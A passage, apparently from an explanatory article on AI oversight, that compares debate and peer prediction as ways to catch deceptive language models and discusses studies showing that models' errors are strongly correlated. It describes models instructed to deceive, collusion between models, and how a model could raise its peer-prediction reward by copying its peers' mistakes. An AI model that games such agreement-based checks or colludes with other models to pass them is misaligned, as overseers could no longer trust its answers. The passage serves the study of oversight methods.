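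Direct judging did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Peer prediction unexpectedly became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. It used roughly two to three times the resources of direct judging.

However, the conditions favoured honesty. In the training experiment, the scores came from four copies of the same model, and only one had instructions to deceive. This corresponds to the first column of the table of payments, where honesty wins. The four copies had no shared reason to prefer the same false answer, such as a user's obvious hopes. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover models that deceive alone and that collusion needs more research. They also found that the training hardly changed undamaged models, so it has so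 far restored lost truthfulness but has not clearly made ordinary models more truthful.

### Independence between models

For agreement to be evidence of truth, reporters must be independent, meaning that they agree only because the same fact influenced both of them. Once the fact is known, learning that one reporter made a mistake should not change the probability that the other made it too.

Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so their reward is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time and their reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The reward nearly triples though neither system is more accurate, so a policy could raise its reward by learning to repeat its peers' mistakes.

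Current models' errors are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT‑4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the correlation between people's errors is usually only 0.1 to 0.3.

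*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The random variation in two models' answers to the same question was almost uncorrelated, which makes them look independent. But the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. So pooling 15 models barely reduced their bias on two sets of questions, whereas independent errors would have shrunk to about a quarter of their size. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this.

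Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models that share a developer or underlying design make more similar errors, so mixing developers should help a little. However, the later study found no clear difference within families. The 2025 paper also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that models could become less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

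Giving the reporters different evidence is more promising. One could read clinical trials and the other prescribing guidelines. Neither should see what the user hopes to hear, because they could then be rewarded for agreeing on that. This would not correct any misconception that both learned from their training text.

### What each method assumes

| | Debate | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Can tell who is right once the dispute is narrow enough, and checks what each side claims | Needs no opinion about the truth |
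| The participants | At least one can find the flaw in a false answer | Mostly report honestly, with independent errors |
| The question | Breaks down into claims that the judge can check | Gives several reporters separate evidence of the same fact, usually alongside many similar questions |
| What defeats it | A falsehood that is more persuasive than its refutation | A cue or misconception that the reporters share |

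Debate therefore works better when most models share a misconception. If nine models answer that antibiotics cure colds and a tenth correctly answers that they don't, the tenth can win a debate by explaining why, but would score poorly under peer prediction because its answer doesn't match the other nine. Peer prediction works better when the available judges are easily swayed by rhetoric and the reporters have separate sources.

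Both methods work poorly when a user asks whether they were wrong in a quarrel with a friend. The models may debate the user's account or agree about it, but they have only that account, so getting the friend's version would help more than adding another model.
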